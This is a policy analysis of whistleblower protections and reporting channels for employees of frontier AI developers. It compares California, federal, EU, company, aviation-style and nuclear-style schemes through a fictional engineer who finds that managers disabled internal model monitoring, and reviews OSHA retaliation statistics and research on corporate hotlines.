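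Finally, the office would tell the whistleblower what it had done. Three months is too long to wait when a launch is days away, so the office would need to say within a day or two whether it had contacted the company. It should also publish totals for all the reports it received. The FRONTIER Act's annual report would cover only incidents the Under Secretary had reviewed.

### Who should run it

The main candidates have different strengths:

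| Host | Expertise | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour agency | Knows retaliation cases but not AI | Separate from AI policy, but answers to the President | Can order reinstatement and back pay, but cannot stop a launch |
| AI testing institute | Understands models but has little experience with whistleblowers | May rely on companies for fees and cooperation | Usually none over a launch |
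| State attorney general | Has investigators but would need AI specialists | Independent of Washington, but usually elected | Can sue a company that breaks the law |
| Neutral third party | Can hire both kinds of expert | Outside government, but depends on its funders | None |

The Labor Department should keep handling retaliation cases, as it does in nuclear power, where a different agency judges the safety problem. If the department had to do both jobs, it would need to build technical expertise from scratch.

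A testing institute could judge a reported danger fastest. The American one is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, the June draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay experts above the normal federal scale. But the Secretary of Commerce would have appointed the center's director, and the center could have charged fees to the developers whose staff might report them.

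LawAI suggested that if the Trump administration kept some form of the Biden-era reporting requirements for frontier AI developers, the agency that collected the reports would be the natural place for a whistleblower office. At the time, that agency was the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. President Trump had revoked the order behind those requirements in January 2025, so the suggestion depends on whether anything replaced them.

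New York's RAISE Act instead puts an AI office in the Department of Financial Services. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes two reporting channels, one of them open to both developers and the public. The office can also make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It may therefore be able to set its own deadlines for answering employees. The department has experience supervising powerful companies but will have to learn about AI.

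Staff might trust a neutral third party the most. But American whistleblower laws generally don't protect reports to private bodies, so a third party is better suited to giving advice than to receiving evidence.

The best arrangement is probably a single intake office attached to the testing institute, with its own budget and legal duties. Employees could report there without having to work out which agency handles their problem. The office would send retaliation cases to the Labor Department, and a separate nonprofit would advise employees.

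### What companies would have to agree to

A joint office would require more of companies than an ordinary whistleblower law does. The Institute for Law & AI notes that ordinary whistleblower laws require little beyond not retaliating, and that even some commentators who usually oppose regulation, such as Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reacted well to such bills.

Every employment, severance and confidentiality agreement would state that staff may contact the office without telling the company. Gitau and colleagues have drafted a ban on any agreement that an employee "could reasonably" understand as restricting a report, so vague wording would not protect the company.

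Outside testers would keep their access to a model after contacting the office, unless the company could show an unrelated reason to remove it. Sayidali and colleagues warn that a developer can otherwise use its terms of service to cut off a researcher who finds something inconvenient. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers' safety frameworks to be audited each year and would let the auditors speak to personnel as well as read records. The office could ask for the same access.

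The bill would also require each large developer to name three people the government could contact. At least one should be an independent director, whom officials could call if a whistleblower accused senior managers.

A company might have one day to answer if a launch is imminent and a week otherwise. In its reply, the company would state what it knows, what it plans to do and who made the decision. It would also promise not to try to identify the whistleblower.

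All staff would take the same short training every year, so that taking it would not mark anyone out as a possible whistleblower.

Companies could write most of this into contracts now. Without a law, though, an employee would have to sue to enforce the promises, and a company could drop them from its next contract.

### Objections

The office might receive more weak reports than it could handle. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024, and Beri and Baker cite estimates that 30 to 50 people review them, or at least 500 tips each. An urgent warning can wait behind thousands of bad ones, a problem Beri and Baker underestimate when they argue that false tips hardly weaken the incentive to obey the law unless officials act on them. A separate channel for people who work with the models would help. The nuclear regulator, whose reports come largely from people with knowledge of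 a plant, receives only a few hundred allegations a year. Rewards also attract weak claims, and Debevoise suggests that closer scrutiny of claims may partly explain the fall in SEC awards in 2025. An office that paid nothing for most reports would receive fewer weak claims.

Companies have good reason to worry about their secrets, because an office that held evidence from every frontier developer would be an obvious target for spies. The office should hold as little as possible. It would never need a model's weights, and employees could often tell it where a test result was stored instead of sending a copy. Officials could then read the file at the company, under the kind of limits on copying and note-taking that the FRONTIER Act allows for auditors. They would have to request a broad set of files, since asking for one document might reveal who had mentioned it.

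Classified work needs a separate route. Three of the four people who sought anonymity in Beri and Baker's sample had leaked government secrets to journalists or WikiLeaks, and sending such material through a public web form would be no safer. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends that a government-run AI project let staff object to dangers through a process copied from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A panel of three, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical disagreement. A representative can speak for the employee, who stays anonymous and can appeal. Contractors would need access too. But the panel would belong to the project it was judging, and it is legally untested whether whistleblower law covers people who use such channels. Congress would have to settle that, and should let a cleared inspector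 general receive the same reports.

The risk of political control is harder to remove. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, who would have no fixed term. An administration could bury reports about companies it favoured or use reports against companies it disliked. The Canary Institute's analysis cites the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government created without a statute in 2022 and dissolved by departmental memo in January 2025, while the board was investigating the hacking of telephone companies. The analysis also notes that the Supreme Court has since ended legal protections against the removal of agency officials, so even a fixed term might not protect a director. A statute would make the office harder to abolish. Publishing report totals and giving whistleblowers a protected second route to Congress or a state attorney general would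 make reports harder to hide, but these safeguards would not force officials to act.

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a channel run jointly by rival developers could become a place to compare launch plans. A government office would reduce this risk because each company would deal with officials rather than its rivals. If one company's report revealed a hazard that others shared, the office could describe the failure and the remedy without giving names, prices or launch dates. Each company would then decide for itself whether to delay a launch. An agreement to delay together would be much riskier, so companies should get written guidance from the antitrust authorities before discussing one. They should also get this guidance before jointly funding a private intake body.

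An office could also damage trust inside safety teams. Researchers need to share half-formed worries, and they may write fewer of them down if any colleague could send them to the government. Managers might respond to a report by showing test results to fewer people, which would make the next danger harder to notice. No study has measured these effects in AI companies. Beri and Baker expect social pressure to be strong there because so many AI researchers know one another.

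The office could limit the damage by investigating the hazard before asking who was to blame, and by not treating a tentative note as proof of misconduct. It could also encourage staff to raise a problem with their team first, without requiring them to. If a company restricted access to test results soon after a report, the office should ask the company why.

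## One safety concern followed through each system, and what is known about results

In this fictional case, an engineer at a large AI developer in San Francisco maintains the computers that run the company's models. She does not work on safety. While tracing a fault, she finds that the monitoring system recorded nothing for nine days. A colleague tells her that managers had switched it off so that internal tests of a new model would finish sooner. The company plans to release the model in three weeks. As far as she knows, the tests hurt nobody and broke no law.

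Her discovery resembles the warning that two OpenAI employees gave executives before the Hugging Face breach. It is awkward to report because the decision that worries her also removed most of the evidence. Without the logs, she cannot say what the model did in those nine days.

The table shows what would happen to her under each system. The federal bill has not passed, and the last three rows describe hypothetical AI versions of the aviation and nuclear schemes.

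| System | Whom may she tell? | Does protection apply? | What must the recipient do, and by when? | Remedy if the company fires her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California law (SB 53 and section 1102.5) | A manager, a colleague with authority to investigate, or a government agency | Only if she reasonably believes the company broke a rule, such as its own safety framework | Nothing by a fixed date, since SB 53's monthly updates are for safety staff | She can sue for lost pay and other damages |
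| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | The same managers and colleagues, regulators, law enforcement or Congress | Probably, if she can point to a substantial and specific danger | Nothing | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs |
| European rules, for a colleague in Paris | The company, a national authority or the AI Office | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach, which is uncertain before release | Acknowledge the report in about a week and give feedback within three months, or sometimes six | Full compensation under French law |
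| Company policy alone, on OpenAI's model | Managers, the Compliance team or an anonymous hotline | Only as a promise from the company | Review the concern, with no deadline unless it counts as misconduct | None that the policy lets her enforce in court |
| Aviation-style near-miss reports | A neutral body | The body hides her name but cannot bind her employer | Read the report within three to five days and warn whoever can fix the hazard | None |
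| Aviation-style committee | A panel from the company, its staff and an agency | Yes, if the panel accepts her report | Investigate and recommend a fix, by a date the agreement would set | Whatever the agreement provides |
| Nuclear-style regulator | The company's concerns programme or the regulator | Only if she reports a violation, although the regulator would accept the concern without one | Assess the concern, by a date the law would set | Reinstatement, lost pay, damages and legal costs |

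### Promises she could hold the company to

In California, her legal position depends largely on the wording of the company's safety framework, which is published online. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a large developer's framework to cover risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If the company promised in its framework to monitor every internal test, switching the monitoring off broke that promise and therefore state law, so section 1102.5 would protect her report. If it promised only "appropriate" monitoring, she would have to argue that nine days without any was inappropriate. The company could also reply that a test is not "internal use", a term the act does not define.

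The company may have committed another violation that she can't check. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If the latest summary falsely said that monitoring ran throughout the tests, the company may have broken the law. But the office receives these summaries in confidence, so she would not know what it said. The company does not have to publish its transparency report on the new model until it releases the model.

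Her job title would not matter under the U.S. Senate bill, but the missing logs would make her claim harder to support. She would need a reasonable belief that the company had failed to respond properly to a specific danger, which is hard to identify when nobody was monitoring the model. She would have a better argument if the same monitoring also guarded against theft of the model's weights, because the bill covers security lapses separately.

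Under a policy like OpenAI's, she could normally expect an update within 30 days, but only if managers had deliberately broken the company's safety rules. She might not find out whether they had until after she reported her concern.

Even the 30-day update would come after the release, and the European feedback could too. A body like NASA would read her report in time but could only pass the warning on. Of the recipients in the table, only a nuclear-style regulator would clearly have the power to hold up a release over a danger that broke no rule.

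The aviation schemes would suit her better if she had switched the monitoring off herself by mistake.

### What she could recover

Suppose the company fires her for the report and she wins under the federal bill. She earned $300,000 a year and spent 18 months without work, so she lost $450,000 in salary. She also lost $2 million in equity, which brings her total loss to $2.45 million. Double back pay on the salary gives her $900,000.

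| How the court treats the equity | Award | Compared with her loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | $900,000 | $1.55 million short |
| Adds it once, as damages | $2.9 million | $450,000 over |
| Counts it as back pay and doubles it | $4.9 million | $2.45 million over |

These figures leave out interest and legal costs. If the court ignores the equity, she recovers 37% of what she lost. She would have to be out of work for 80 months before the doubled salary also covered the lost shares.

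Doubling the salary adds $450,000 to her award, while counting the equity adds at least $2 million. A law that expressly included equity in ordinary back pay would compensate her fully, whereas double back pay without equity would still be less than she lost.

The bill does not specify which of these applies. The amendment that Gitau and colleagues propose would produce the outcome in the last row of the table.

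Reinstatement could solve part of the problem without anyone having to value the shares. The bill would restore her seniority, and if the company also had to treat the 18 months as time worked, her shares might vest as though she had never left. But she may not want to work again for the managers who fired her.

Gitau and colleagues also argue that including equity would make the cost of retaliation proportionate to the harm. They compare a $600,000 payout with a company that spends $6 billion a year on shares for its staff. But even $4.9 million is less than 0.1% of that budget. Including equity would probably do little to deter a company of that size, though it would matter a great deal to an engineer deciding whether to report.

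### How retaliation complaints end

She would first have to complain to the Labor Department. The table combines OSHA figures from fiscal years 2018 to 2023 on how such complaints end.

| Law | Decisions | In the employee's favour | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn | Moved to federal court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR21 (aviation) | 484 | 3% | 17% | 68% | 12% | 0% |
| Section 211 (nuclear) | 159 | 1% | 27% | 57% | 11% | 4% |
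| Sarbanes-Oxley (listed companies) | 803 | 1% | 19% | 58% | 10% | 11% |
| All laws OSHA enforces | 19,003 | 1% | 24% | 57% | 16% | 2% |

OSHA counts settlements as positive outcomes for the employee, which gives a success rate of about one in four. Without settlements, the rate is about one in 100. How well an employee fared depends on the terms of the settlement, but the figures omit these, so a settlement for a month's pay counts the same as one that returns $2 million in shares.

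The high dismissal rate is also hard to interpret. Some employees whose complaints were dismissed had weak evidence, and others may have reported something the law did not cover, which is the engineer's main risk, but OSHA's figures do not separate the two groups. The figures also leave out employees who lost at this stage and later won before a judge. Nearly three-quarters of the 2023 decisions came under the general workplace safety law, so the smaller aviation, nuclear and securities totals are probably a better guide for AI.

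The last column covers people who stopped waiting for OSHA's decision and went to court. Some laws allow this after 180 or 210 days, according to OSHA's *What to Expect During a Whistleblower Investigation*. The AI bill would give the engineer the same option.

She might well need it, because the average investigation took 279 days in March 2020, up from 150 in 2010, according to Government Executive's *Watchdog* (2020). At her salary, 279 days without work would cost her about $229,000.

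Delays were worse in the region that includes California. The Labor Department Office of Inspector General (2021) reviewed a sample of cases there and found that 88% had exceeded the legal time limit, by an average of 634 days. In 96% of the cases, investigators had left at least one essential element of the investigation incomplete. According to Whistleblower Network News, the audit followed a whistleblower's complaint about the regional office itself. The auditors found no misconduct and thought heavy caseloads were partly to blame.

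Slow investigations are an old problem. In an earlier evaluation, the Labor Department Office of Inspector General found that nuclear cases took an average of 81 days, when the limit was 30.

The audits are several years old, but OSHA has since lost staff. Its whistleblower programme had 145 full-time employees in 2023 and 114 in 2025, according to *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, an article by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers. New cases rose slightly over the same period, from 3,243 to 3,352, so the yearly number of new cases per employee rose from about 22 to about 29.

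The department's budget proposal for 2027 would move 38 of those employees to a new Office of Civil Rights. The office would handle retaliation complaints under every law except the general workplace safety law, so it would presumably receive AI complaints. Specialist investigators might decide such cases better. But the office would also take over other civil rights work, and the proposal does not explain how the office would divide its time.

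### Do company hotlines work?

Most whistleblowers report inside the company first, and the engineer would probably do the same. Two studies published in May 2020 looked at what happens to internal reports.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed the nearly two million reports that AIWI cites in favour of internal channels. The data came from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of company hotlines. About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment, and 8% concerned workplace safety. Only 0.7% concerned accounting, although Congress required listed companies to have these channels because of accounting fraud.

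The researchers then compared how many reports each company received with its later fines and lawsuits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) is their summary of an earlier version of the paper, which covered more than 900 companies. It reports that an increase of one standard deviation in hotline use, roughly the gap between an average company and a fairly heavy user, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% lower total settlement costs. The final paper reports the same pattern, though its exact figures may differ.

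Companies that used their reporting systems heavily faced fewer lawsuits, which is good evidence that more reports do not simply mean more wrongdoing. But heavy users were also more profitable and, among the larger companies, less likely to have weak corporate governance, so good management may explain part of the difference. Stubben and Welch could not read the text of the reports, so they could not check whether a particular warning had prevented a lawsuit.

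An earlier version of the paper also found no sign that companies with more internal reports had more reports to regulators. That should reassure a company that fears heavy use of its hotline will lead staff to report to the government.

In *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) tested whether hotlines worked by sending four made-up concerns to each of nearly 250 companies. One-fifth of the companies had some obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that bounced. About 10% did not respond in time.

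The working paper, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), describes the test in more detail. Soltes drew the companies at random from 685 large and medium-sized listed firms and gave each two weeks to answer. The concerns involved delayed invoices, a possible bribe, a colleague at a neo-Nazi rally, and an employee who missed out on work because he did not drink. At one company, an employee used caller ID to ring back someone who had called the "anonymous" line. Another company accepted anonymous emails only from its own staff's work accounts. Thirteen percent of the companies discouraged anonymous reporting in their codes of conduct.

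The answers also varied. In the bribery question, a city council member wanted to use the company's car park for his child's school. Forty-six companies answered without asking for more facts, and they split almost evenly between yes and no. It is much harder to judge whether a model is safe to test without monitoring.

Soltes found that most companies answer messages sent to their hotlines, which suggests the hotlines are not only for show. But he sent no follow-up messages and did not measure whether companies would investigate a real complaint fairly or protect the person who made it. Smaller companies, which he left out, may do worse.

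The test would be easy to repeat at AI companies, none of which has shown that it regularly measures how well its reporting channel works. With a company's consent, an outside evaluator could send its hotline a fictional report about disabled monitoring and publish how long the company took to answer. Consent would also avoid a problem Soltes faced, when his university's lawyers worried that false reports might make the university liable.

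### Shared features and the differences that matter most

Whichever system the engineer uses, someone will probably have to ask her company why it switched off the monitoring, because only the company knows. An outside recipient of her report can insist on an answer but still depends on the company's records, and nine days of those records do not exist.

OSHA counts the outcomes of retaliation complaints, Stubben and Welch counted fines and lawsuits, and Soltes counted replies, but none of these counts shows whether anyone fixed the danger. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission comes closer, because it reports how many safety concerns it confirms.

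For the engineer, the most important difference is whether she must report a broken rule to be protected. She would have to in California and Europe, but not under the federal bill. For the public, it matters more whether the person who receives her report can act within three weeks. Her equity is the next most important factor, since it could determine whether she can afford to report.

She can settle part of this today by reading her company's safety framework. If it plainly commits the company to monitoring internal tests, California law already protects her report. Otherwise, she may have to wait for Congress to pass a law that does.
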